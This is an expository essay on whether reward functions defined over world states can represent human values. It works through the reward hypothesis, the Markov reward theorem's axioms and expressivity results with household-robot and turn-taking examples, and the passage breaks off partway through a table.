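# Can a reward defined over the states of the world represent human values?

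## What is a reward over states, and what would it mean for it to represent human values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies use a form of it to shape how chatbots answer. Someone has to supply the rule that turns what happens into a number. In the standard version, that rule depends only on the state, meaning the condition of the world at that moment. Whether such a rule can represent what people care about is partly a philosophical question, but since about 2019 researchers have also been proving theorems about it.

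### A robot, a cup and a dishwasher

The usual model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state after each action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that if you know the present state, also knowing the past would not help you predict what each action would lead to.

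Take a household robot with one job, which is to get a dirty cup from the table into the dishwasher. Five states will do.

| State | Reward for each step spent there | Actions, besides waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table | −1 | pick it up |
| Cup in the gripper, at the table | −1 | carry slowly, carry quickly, let go |
| Cup in the gripper, halfway across the room | −1 | carry slowly, let go |
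| Cup in the dishwasher | +10 | none, the task ends |
| Cup broken on the floor | −20 | none, the task ends |

The −1 is a small penalty for time. Carrying the cup slowly takes two steps and never fails. Carrying it quickly takes one step, but the robot drops and breaks the cup one time in ten. Letting go always breaks the cup.

A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to some moment. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor once for every step that came before. With a discount of 0.9, the history in which the robot picks up the cup and carries it slowly has the return

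−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58,

and the history in which it hurries and gets away with it has the return

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2.

The return for hurrying and dropping the cup is −18.1. The robot can't choose whether the cup drops, but it can choose a policy, which is a rule for which action to take in each situation. The policy of hurrying has an expected return of 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × (−18.1) = 3.77, so a robot that maximises expected return carries the cup slowly. If the chance of a drop falls from one in ten to one in twenty, the expected return of hurrying rises to about 4.99, and a robot with the same reward function hurries, breaking one cup in twenty on average to save a step. The owner may or may not agree with that trade-off, but the −20 for a broken cup determines it, even if whoever typed the number was only thinking "broken cups are bad".

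### What the number means and what it attaches to

Reward is easily confused with the value function and with human values. The value function gives the expected return from a state onward under a particular policy. The state with the cup in the gripper at the table has a reward of −1, but its value is 6.2 if the robot goes on to carry the cup slowly and 5.3 if it hurries. Value depends on the policy and on how the room works, while the reward function is just the middle column of the table. Human values are the things people care about, and have only the word "value" in common with the value function.

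A reward of −20 means nothing by itself, according to Abel and Ho (2026) in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They treat reward numbers like the symbols of a language, which get their meaning from what they refer to. Here, that is a set of preferences over policies. Multiplying every reward in the table by ten doesn't change the robot's choices. To show that the rewards represent human values, we therefore need to show that the ordering they produce matches the ordering people have, not that a cup is worth twenty of anything.

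The table assigns rewards to states. A designer could also assign them to pairs of a state and an action, for instance by penalizing the robot for carrying the cup quickly even when it arrives intact. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, count both as Markov rewards, since both depend only on the current step.

Rewards on observations are different. An observation is what the agent, or a person judging it, receives from the environment, such as a camera image. If the broken pieces lie behind the sofa, the image may look just like one of a tidy room, and a reward computed from that image has to be the same in both cases. (This is partial observability: observations do not settle which state the world is in.)

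Finally, a reward can depend on the whole history. The designer could reward the robot for having asked before it touched the cup, even though the kitchen looks the same afterwards either way. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if someone's preferences over histories can be put into numbers, a suitable history reward follows trivially, because the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step changed the value of the history so far. But computing this reward may require a complete memory of the history. The number of possible histories also grows rapidly with their length, which makes such a reward a poor target for learning. Most of the hard results therefore concern Markov rewards.

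### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can adequately describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. This claim about goals is separate from a later proposal by David Silver, Sutton and others that reward is enough to account for intelligence and its abilities.

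Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, compare its role to that of the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, because researchers mostly assume it and seldom argue about it. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects it, with proofs that Markov rewards cannot express three natural kinds of task. Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions, or axioms, that a set of preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold for it, which seems more useful than judging the hypothesis true or false.

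Whether the hypothesis holds for human values matters a good deal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If it holds, a designer who is unhappy with a reward function can be sure that a better one exists. If it fails, there are aims that no reward function can convey, and the designer needs a different tool. Skalse and Abate draw this conclusion and add that most algorithms that learn a reward from human data fit a single Markov reward to those data. Using such an algorithm therefore means assuming the hypothesis before collecting any data.

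Bowling and colleagues distinguish preferences held by the agent itself from those held by a designer, who may see more than the agent does, or see different things. Human values are a case of the second kind. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who will maximise whatever reward Alice writes. Whether a reward can convey to Bob what Alice wants is a separate question from what she wants.

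### Three standards for "represent"

Results in this area can look contradictory, usually because they use different standards for what counts as expressing a task. For example, one theorem may show that a reward can express any task, and another that it can express almost no tasks of some natural kind.

The least demanding standard requires only that the policy people want be optimal under the reward. A designer can meet it by giving the robot a reward of 0 whenever it does what the desired policy would do in its current state, and −1 otherwise. The desired policy then earns 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state that policy actually reaches earns less. This works for any desired policy that picks one definite action in each state, so Skalse and Abate call the problem "rather trivial" under this standard. If other policies may also be optimal, a reward of zero everywhere is enough,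 because it makes every policy optimal, as Abel and Herrmann (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. But to write the first kind of reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, and the reward only restates that knowledge.

A stricter standard is that the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. In the cup example, suppose slow carrying is the desired policy and we use the 0 and −1 scheme. A robot that picks up the cup and lets go of it departs from the desired policy once, at the second step, for a return of −0.9. A robot that never touches the cup departs from it at every step forever, for a return of −10. The scheme therefore ranks smashing the cup well above leaving it alone, and equal to hurrying, which usually works. The rewards in the table give smashing −18.1 and leaving the cup alone −10, which is surely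 closer to the owner's view. Both reward functions make slow carrying optimal, so they are equally good if we judge them only by their best policy.

Abel and colleagues make the same point with a small grid containing a goal and a fire. The instruction "Reach the goal as fast as possible" specifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

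This matters because finding the globally best policy is typically not feasible in a complex environment (Skalse and Abate mention robotics). Training instead produces an imperfect policy that scores well, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly. If the agent learns while it is in use, the reward also has to be right about the policies the agent follows before training ends, because its mistakes during that time can break real cups.

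Under the most demanding standard, the reward must correctly rank all probability distributions over histories, meaning all gambles on how things might go. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). Most people would put the three outcomes in that order. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of driving safely and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. With these returns, setting off ranks above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. A person could agree with the order of the three definite outcomes and still be appalled by taking that risk.

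We consider every gamble, including ones that no policy in this particular kitchen or street could bring about, because a reward that is right about all gambles stays right when somebody moves the dishwasher, while one that only ranks policies correctly in a single kitchen may not. Bowling and colleagues define goals without any reference to the environment. People prefer some histories to others, and the environment then limits which of them can happen.

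A reward that meets the most demanding standard also meets the other two, as long as people judge a policy only by the histories it leads to. This condition can fail, because people sometimes also care about what could have happened. A reward may fall short by a little or a lot. Muslimani and colleagues propose measuring this with a rank correlation between a person's comparisons of pairs of such gambles and comparisons of the same pairs by expected return. The correlation runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for a perfect match.

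### Where human values strain the scheme

At least four features of human values sit awkwardly with a single number per state.

People value many things at once. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Having several aims does not by itself rule out a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and that the state description can include weights that change with context. Aims that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, are harder to combine. A reward function will trade one against the other at some rate, whether or not anyone believes such a rate exists.

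People also care how things came about. A robot can leave a kitchen clean by washing the dishes or by throwing them into a neighbour's garden, and the kitchen can look the same either way. Including the garden in the description of the state distinguishes the two cases. It is less clear how a reward over states could account for a broken promise that left no trace anywhere.

People also care about things they never see. The owner would mind if the robot read private letters while the house was empty, even if this never came to light. Abel and Ho remark that when an agent receives only a stream of observations, anything it wants must be about steering what it can observe. The owner's wish that the letters stay unread is about more than what the owner can observe.

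People's goals change, but formal accounts typically treat them as fixed, as Abel and Ho also observe. The −20 for a broken cup stays at −20 even after the owner decides they don't like the cup.

### Four separate questions

"Can a reward over states represent human values?" runs together four questions, and a yes to one of them leaves the others open.

1. Does a suitable reward function exist? This is the question for the theorems, and the answer depends on which of the three standards is in force and on how much the state includes.
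2. Can anyone compute it from what is observed? A reward that depends on whether the cup is broken is of little use if neither the camera nor the owner can see behind the sofa.
3. Can anyone find it? The right function might exist, and be computable, and still be one that no designer would think to write down and no learning method would recover from what people say and do.
4. Does training on it give the agent the intended aims? A robot trained with a faultless reward, in a kitchen where the dishwasher is the only white box, may have learned to put cups into white boxes.

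## What must preferences be like for a reward to capture them?

If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate and chocolate to apples, no reward function can reproduce their preferences, because the reward for apples would have to be greater than itself. Preferences can also fail in less obvious ways. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward that depends only on the current step can express a person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

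They use the most demanding of the three standards, which requires the reward to rank all gambles over histories correctly. They define a goal as such a ranking. One policy is better than another if, from some number of steps onward, people prefer the gamble over histories it leads to. If two policies lead to the same gamble, people must be indifferent between them, so they can't care what the robot would have done in a room it never enters.

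The histories can consist of whatever the designer observes. If the designer sees the full state and the robot's actions, the theorem is about rewards over states and actions.

### Four axioms and a utility function

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues illustrate some of them with examples involving fruit and chocolate.

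*Completeness* means that for any two gambles, you either prefer one or are indifferent between them. It allows you to be equally happy with an apple and a banana, but it rules out having no answer about how they compare.

*Transitivity* rules out the circle above. If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you must prefer an apple to chocolate.

*Independence* requires that your preference between two gambles not depend on what they have in common. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana and can choose between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. One gets you an apple on heads, the other gets you a banana, and both get you chocolate on tails. You should prefer the apple coin, however small the chance of heads. To see why, suppose the coin has already landed but you haven't seen it. If it landed tails, you get chocolate whichever coin you chose, and if it landed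 heads, you'd rather have the apple.

*Continuity* means that any option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. If you prefer apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, there must be some weighted coin, giving you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, that you would be equally happy to flip or to trade for a banana.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four axioms exactly when there is a utility function, u, that gives each history a number such that people always prefer the gamble with the higher average number. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, illustrate how to construct u. The best outcome gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets its break-even point, which is the chance of the best outcome at which you would be indifferent between that outcome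 for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once it is made, your preferences determine every other number.

We can use this to test the robot's reward table. It gave a return of 4.58 for carrying the cup slowly to the dishwasher, −10 for never touching it and −18.1 for smashing it. The return for never touching the cup is therefore about 36 per cent of the way from the worst return to the best. An owner whose preferences match these rewards would be indifferent between leaving the dirty cup on the table and a gamble with a 36 per cent chance that it ends up in the dishwasher and a 64 per cent chance that it is smashed. I doubt many owners would accept that gamble, so the −20 penalty is probably too mild.

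### A reward that needs the whole past

Once we have a utility function, we can give a formula for the history reward mentioned earlier, in which the reward for a step is the change that the step makes. Let h be the history so far, t the latest step, and ht the history with that step added. The reward is

r(t; h) = u(ht) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards along a history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. Ranking histories by total reward therefore gives the same order as the person's preferences. If rewards can depend on the whole past, the four classical axioms are enough for the reward hypothesis to hold.

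Suppose the owner wants the robot to ask before it moves a cup. Only asking has a utility of 0, moving the cup without asking has a utility of −5, and asking and then moving it has a utility of 10. The reward for moving the cup is then −5 if the robot did not ask and 10 if it did, even though the kitchen and the action are the same in both cases.

In this case the robot only has to remember one fact. But the four axioms also allow a utility function that gives every history an unrelated number. A robot with ten possible observations and four actions has 40 possible steps, and about 10³² possible histories of twenty steps. If the utilities of these histories follow no pattern, the robot can't store or compute them, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an outside observer with limited memory may not be able to either. So a suitable reward can exist even if no one can compute it.

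### Temporal γ-indifference

For a reward to depend only on the current step, we need to limit how much the past can change what people want next. Bowling and colleagues do this with a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference (γ is gamma, the usual symbol for a discount factor). If the same step t is added before two possible futures, A and B, the strength of the preference between them must be multiplied by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t.

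"Strength of preference" sounds like something we can't talk about until we have numbers. But people can express it by choosing between gambles. If you prefer A to B by as much as you prefer C to D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), and so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). That amounts to being indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. With unequal weights, the same trick gives the axiom:

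p (t·A) + (1 − p) B ∼ p (t·B) + (1 − p) A.

Here t·A is the future A with the step t in front of it, p is the probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and ∼ means indifference. The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to picture because p is then one half. A coin toss decides whether you go to a concert or a film, and one of the two outings begins with a dull bus ride. The condition requires you not to mind which outing has the bus ride, since your chance of taking the bus is the same either way.

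The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0 and average utility ranks gambles as the person does. In words, a history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of everything after it. If we apply the equation again and again, we get the familiar discounted sum, except that each step may have its own discount.

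One direction of the proof is short. If A is a history h and B is the empty history, which has utility 0, then writing the axiom in utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t) u(h). This is the theorem's equation, with u(t) as the reward for the step.

We can check the axiom on two-step histories. Let t be a moment's delay with a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. Let A be the step in which the cup reaches the dishwasher, worth 10, and B the step in which it breaks, worth −20.

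- With the delay in front, A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and B is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. The gap between them was 30 and is now 27, which is 0.9 times as large.
- The left side of the axiom has an average utility of (8 + 0.9 × (−20)) / 1.9 = −5.26.
- The right side has an average utility of (−19 + 0.9 × 10) / 1.9 = −5.26, so the person is indifferent, as the axiom requires.

The preferences of the owner who wants the robot to ask first fail the same check. Suppose leaving the cup alone is worth 0 whether or not the robot asks, while moving it is worth −5 if the robot hasn't asked and 10 if it has. Asking changes the difference between moving the cup and leaving it from −5 to 10, so the discount for asking would have to be −2, which the axiom doesn't allow. No per-step reward fits these preferences unless the designer adds to the state whether the robot has asked.

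Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the reward from a person's preferences. It compares only single steps and steps done twice in a row, so nobody has to rank long histories. The reward for a step t is its utility, u(t), and the step's discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, where t·t is the step done twice. With n possible steps, the work grows roughly as n log n. But the person has to give exact break-even odds, and for a robot with a camera, n would be the number of possible images times the number of actions.

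### Earlier versions, and a discount that varies

Most of reinforcement learning uses one fixed discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of sensible-looking preferences that no fixed discount can fit. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With a discount of 0.9, the rewards that fit the agent's other routes make staying on the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, so the middle path ranks above the high one. Every other fixed discount below 1 also reverses their order.

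Pitis adds three axioms to the classical four. The most important is dynamic consistency, which requires that if you prefer one plan to another for what to do after an action, you still prefer it once you have taken the action. Together, the axioms imply an equation much like the later theorem's, with a discount for each state-action pair. The discount can be greater than 1 for some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

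Pitis also shows that for any fixed discount below 1 that the designer picks, exactly one reward function makes the person's best policy optimal and gives the right value to every state and action under it. That function may rank worse policies in the wrong order, so it is guaranteed to meet only the least demanding of the three standards.

Accounts also differ in what people are supposed to rank. Pitis has them rank pairs of a starting state and a policy. A history in which the robot nearly went somewhere dangerous doesn't show how the robot would have behaved there, so someone ranking histories has to guess.

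Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh again consider preferences over histories, and use only one extra axiom at a time. Each axiom in this table is stricter than the one above it and gives a simpler formula.

| Added to the four classical axioms | What it means | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any history may be better or worse than any other | A separate number for each history |
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which future you prefer | Reward for the first step, plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest |
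| Additivity | The past never changes how strongly you prefer it either | Plain sum of the rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | A number for the last state minus a number for the first |

Chess fits the bottom row because only the final result counts, but figure skating doesn't, because the judges score the whole performance. If "values defined over the states of the world" meant only the bottom row, it would exclude the values of anyone who cares how things came about. An ordinary reward function is less restrictive, because it can also reward the states and actions along the way.

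Temporal γ-indifference covers the two middle rows. Bowling and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to additivity when every discount is 1, and to memorylessness when discounts may also be greater than 1. Their theorem holds even if the environment isn't Markov, and it applies both to tasks that end (with a discount of 0 at the end) and to tasks that go on forever.

### Choices without a ranking

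No theorem can establish whether human values meet the axioms. Most of the debate is about completeness, and much of it goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Chang calls two things incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if no comparative relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Incommensurable things can still be comparable. There may be no common unit for justice and mercy, for example, but justice can still contribute more than mercy to a secure and legitimate state.

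The objection that values have no common currency applies to the four classical axioms taken together, since they jointly imply a utility function, which is a common currency. Someone who is sure there is no common currency must reject at least one axiom, but can choose which, and need not choose completeness.

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues argue against completeness with the example of happiness and justice, which some people think cannot be compared. I don't think this example is enough, because completeness is about comparing particular histories and gambles over them, and Chang argues that particular cases can be comparable even when the values behind them are not. For instance, the happiness of achieving a lifelong goal may well do more for someone's life than a lukewarm cup of coffee, even if happiness and the pleasures of taste cannot be compared in general.

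A better example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses it to explain the small-improvement test. The student prefers neither option. If he thought they were equally good, any small improvement to one of them should settle the matter. But he would still be torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. He therefore doesn't consider the options equally good, and has no ranking of them.

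Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, applies the test to careers in accounting and skydiving and concludes instead that they are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she connects the neglect of this relation with the problem of aligning AI. The axiom still fails under parity, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

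A minority of philosophers think that one of the student's options is better and he just doesn't know which. If so, the right reward exists, and the difficulty is finding it. John Broome argues that such cases are vague, meaning that it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang replies that Broome's argument relies on the idea that the slightest advantage settles which option is better, which is plausible only for things we can measure in units.

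A reward function ranks every pair of options, even when people have no ranking of their own. Wang describes a study of how to allocate donated livers, in which one candidate rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once somebody sets the penalty, the rule can rank any two patients, including pairs that no doctor would be willing to rank. The researchers simulated hundreds of such rules and left the choice among them to policymakers. An arbitrary ranking matters more when the stakes are higher. Wang is happy for a machine to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong to settle the student's choice by tossing a coin.

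### Risk, fairness and things beyond price

The classic case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who compared two choices. The first is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of a million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of a million too.

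Perhaps these people are making a mistake. That is harder to say about a parent who has one theatre ticket and two children, Ann and Ben, who want it equally. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the ticket, but would much rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Independence rules out this preference, because it requires a gamble between two equally good results to be exactly as good as either.

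We can keep independence by making the toss part of the history, so that "Ben won the toss and got the ticket" is a better history than "Ben got the ticket". But then temporal γ-indifference fails. Giving the ticket to Ben is exactly as good as giving it to Ann if there was no toss, but better if Ben has won one, and no discount can turn a difference of zero into a positive one. A utility function over histories can still represent the parent's preferences, but the reward has to depend on who won the toss.

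Bowling and colleagues defend independence by offering a weaker principle that follows from it and is much harder to reject. If you have a plan for what to do if it rains, and it then rains, you should still think the plan is right. Someone who gives up independence may be able to keep this principle, but has to check whether they can.

The objection to continuity is that some things are beyond price. Compare gaining a dollar, staying as you are and losing a child. Continuity requires some chance of losing the child, greater than zero, that is small enough for a dollar to make up for it. Many people would say that no chance is small enough. But parents who drive their children to the cinema accept a minute risk of a fatal crash for the sake of a film. If safety had strict priority over entertainment, no film could justify the drive. I think most people who say that a life is beyond price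 would, on reflection, accept continuity if the life were given a very large but finite value.

One good can also be superior to another in a weaker sense. Perhaps no number of concerts could make up for losing a friendship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, this kind of superiority may still have a precise numerical measure. For example, each further concert could add so much less than the one before that any number of concerts is worth less than 10, while the friendship is worth 50. A small enough risk to the friendship would still be worth taking for one concert, so continuity holds.

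### Goals after reflection

Psychologists have documented many ways people break these axioms. For example, people prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but once the 100 days have passed, they take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for $110. This violates Temporal γ-indifference, under which delaying both payments by the same 100 days can shrink the difference in their value but can't reverse which one is preferred.

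Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from how people behave in pursuing it. Their theorem is about goals that people can state rationally, so evidence of irrational behaviour doesn't count against it. Pitis likewise thinks we should expect such lapses from minds with limited powers.

This seems right about the $100. Most people who noticed themselves switching would probably call it impatience and wouldn't want a robot to copy it. It may also be right about Allais's gambles, although some people stand by their answers. It doesn't help with Sartre's student. Wang stresses that the choice would still be hard if the student could predict exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him, so there is no error for reflection to remove. Wang and Chang both think that people can settle such choices by deliberating, and that they form a preference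 they didn't have before. If so, the student has no ranking for a reward function to represent until he has made up his mind.

The reply also makes the theorem conditional. A reward exists if a person's considered values obey the axioms, but the theorem gives us no reason to think that they do.

### Later challenges to the hypothesis

A year after helping prove the theorem, David Abel and colleagues argued in *Three Dogmas* that three assumptions have shaped the field too much: the focus on environments at the expense of agents, the idea that learning stops once the agent has solved its task, and the reward hypothesis. They want researchers to abandon the first two but only to take more care with the third. A reward function can only express goals that obey all five axioms, so whoever writes one should know what that rules out. Abel and colleagues also note that preferences are only one way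 to describe a goal, and suggest looking at others, such as goals stated in logic.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, first posted in 2025, argues from biology that two of the axioms fail. It uses the axioms to show how the goals of living things differ from the goals a reward can express, rather than to dispute the hypothesis on its own terms.

One argument against completeness is that evolution produces species in separate niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing makes one better than the other. I don't find this convincing as an argument about reward, because the axiom applies to the preferences of a single agent or designer, and evolution is neither. A grasshopper may have a complete ranking of everything that could happen to it even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

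The argument against independence is stronger. An animal's body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits, so its drives often work as limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximize. Suppose an animal wants as much food as it can get while keeping its average daily risk of being eaten below 5 per cent. A far meadow offers 10 units of food at a risk of 8 per cent, and a near one offers 6 units at 4 per cent, so the animal chooses the near meadow. Now suppose it goes out only on a random half of its days and otherwise stays in its burrow, where there is neither food nor danger. The far meadow now averages 5 units at 4 per cent, and the near one 3 units at 2 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the animal chooses the far meadow. This reversal violates independence, because both options changed in the same way. Adding a large penalty for being eaten doesn't reproduce the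 reversal, because whichever meadow has the higher expected reward still has it when the animal spends half its days at home.

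## Which things that people value cannot be put into a reward over states?

The five axioms determine which preferences fit a Markov reward, but it can be hard to tell from them whether a particular instruction fits. Two groups of researchers have instead started with instructions that somebody might actually give and checked whether any reward conveys them.

Abel and colleagues let Alice describe her task to Bob in three ways, and for each way, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. She can list the policies she finds acceptable. She can rank policies, perhaps marking some as great and some as terrible and leaving the rest unranked. Or she can rank histories of a fixed length, which lets her ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. Alice can choose only the reward, not the states, the actions or how the environment works.

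### Taking turns

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Taking turns is a task of this kind. Suppose a robot reads a bedtime story every Saturday and Sunday and lets either Ann or Ben pick the book. The state is the day, and the action is letting one of the children pick. The parents don't mind who picks on which day, as long as each child gets one of the two days.

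There are four policies that always do the same thing on the same day. Write V(AB) for the return when Ann picks on Saturdays and Ben on Sundays, and likewise for the others. With a discount of 0.9 per story, starting on a Saturday, all the Saturdays together carry a weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 5.26, and all the Sundays a weight of 4.74. So

V(AB) = 5.26 × r(Saturday, Ann) + 4.74 × r(Sunday, Ben),
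V(BA) = 5.26 × r(Saturday, Ben) + 4.74 × r(Sunday, Ann).

Adding these up uses each of the four rewards once. Adding V(AA) and V(BB) also uses each of them once, with the same weights, and therefore

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If both fair policies have a return of 10, the two unfair ones must average 10, so at least one of them does at least as well as taking turns. No choice of the four rewards can give both fair policies a higher return than both unfair ones.

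The equation assumes that Sunday follows Saturday whoever picks the book, but Abel and colleagues prove that the task stays impossible for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. This is because you can turn any policy into a best one by changing what it does in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. The two fair policies differ on both days, so changing one into the other this way passes through an unfair policy that is at least as good as the one you started from.

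If the parents instead only want Ann to pick at least once a weekend, a reward of 1 each time she picks ranks all three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one. But it ranks "Ann picks both" highest, and no reward can make the three equal while keeping the fourth below them.

No reward over states can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position and the robot may start on any square. The reward would have to make always-north, always-south, always-east and always-west all optimal, so every direction would have to be a best move on every square. A robot that turned at every step would then earn as much reward as one that never turned.

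A less interesting failure is that a reward over states can't distinguish policies that differ only in states the robot never reaches. Suppose the owner accepts only a policy under which the robot stays in the kitchen and would leave the private letters alone if it were ever in the study. A robot that stays in the kitchen but would read the letters gets the same rewards, since it never reaches the study.

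Bowling and colleagues explain the two failures differently. The letters conflict with their assumption that two policies leading to the same histories are equally good, so on their account the owner's wish isn't a goal. That seems hasty to anyone who cares about the character of the people (or robots) they live with. They would count taking turns as a goal, but it violates temporal γ-indifference because the parents' preference about Sunday reverses depending on who picked on Saturday.

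### Testing a task by computer

A computer can decide whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment. To calculate a policy's return, multiply the reward for each pair of a state and an action by the number of times the policy is expected to use that pair, after discounting, and add up the results. Those counts are fixed for a given policy, so the return is a linear function of the unknown rewards. Alice's wishes then become linear equations and inequalities, which can be solved by the standard method of linear programming.

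The program by Abel and colleagues takes a list of acceptable policies and searches for a reward function that gives them all the same return. Each must also beat, by at least a margin ε, every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single state. The program makes ε as large as possible. Checking these neighbours is enough, because any series of improvements from another unacceptable policy to the best one passes through a neighbour. If the largest ε is above zero, the program outputs a reward function that works, and otherwise none exists. In the bedtime stories example, the neighbours are the two unfair policies, so the program requires V(AA) + ε ≤ V(AB) and V(BB) + ε ≤ V(BA). Adding these gives 2ε ≤ 0, so no reward function works.

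The test runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the input. But the input includes Alice's list. With three actions, there are 81 definite policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for twenty, so a complete ranking soon becomes too long to write down. The speed also depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. If Alice may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast method for problems of that kind.

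Abel and colleagues measured how common these failures are by running the test on tasks in small environments, which by default had four states, three actions and a discount of 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, usually two. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount, the randomness of the environment, the size of the set and how much its policies differed. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets got larger and, most strikingly, as the policies in them became less alike. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and didn't also have to tie with each other.

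This shows that the bedtime stories are not an isolated case. It doesn't show what share of human wishes would fail, because people don't pick acceptable policies at random, and the researchers warn that the trends may not hold in other environments. The drop for dissimilar policies probably carries over best, since it has the same cause as the failure of taking turns. When people are happy with either of two very different ways of doing something but unhappy with a mixture, a Markov reward that favors both ways tends to favor the mixture too.

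When a task passes the test, the program can build a very good reward for it. In a grid with a goal and a fire, where 35 per cent of moves slipped sideways, the researchers accepted only two extremely cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies steer at right angles to the direction the agent needs to go and wait for a slip to carry it there. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them from the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on slightly different behaviour. However, someone had to solve the problem first in order to list the two acceptable policies.

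### Fairness and minimum standards

Skalse and Abate study three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve caution about risk, and those that depend on what remains possible. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, and they prove that Markov rewards can express almost no tasks in any of the three classes.

When there are several objectives, each has its own reward function, and some rule ranks policies by their returns. Suppose Ann's reward is 1 whenever she picks the story, and Ben's is 1 whenever he does. With the discount of 0.9, a child who always picks has a return of 10.

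| Policy | Ann's return | Ben's return | Return of the worse-off child | Children with at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann always picks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben always picks | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
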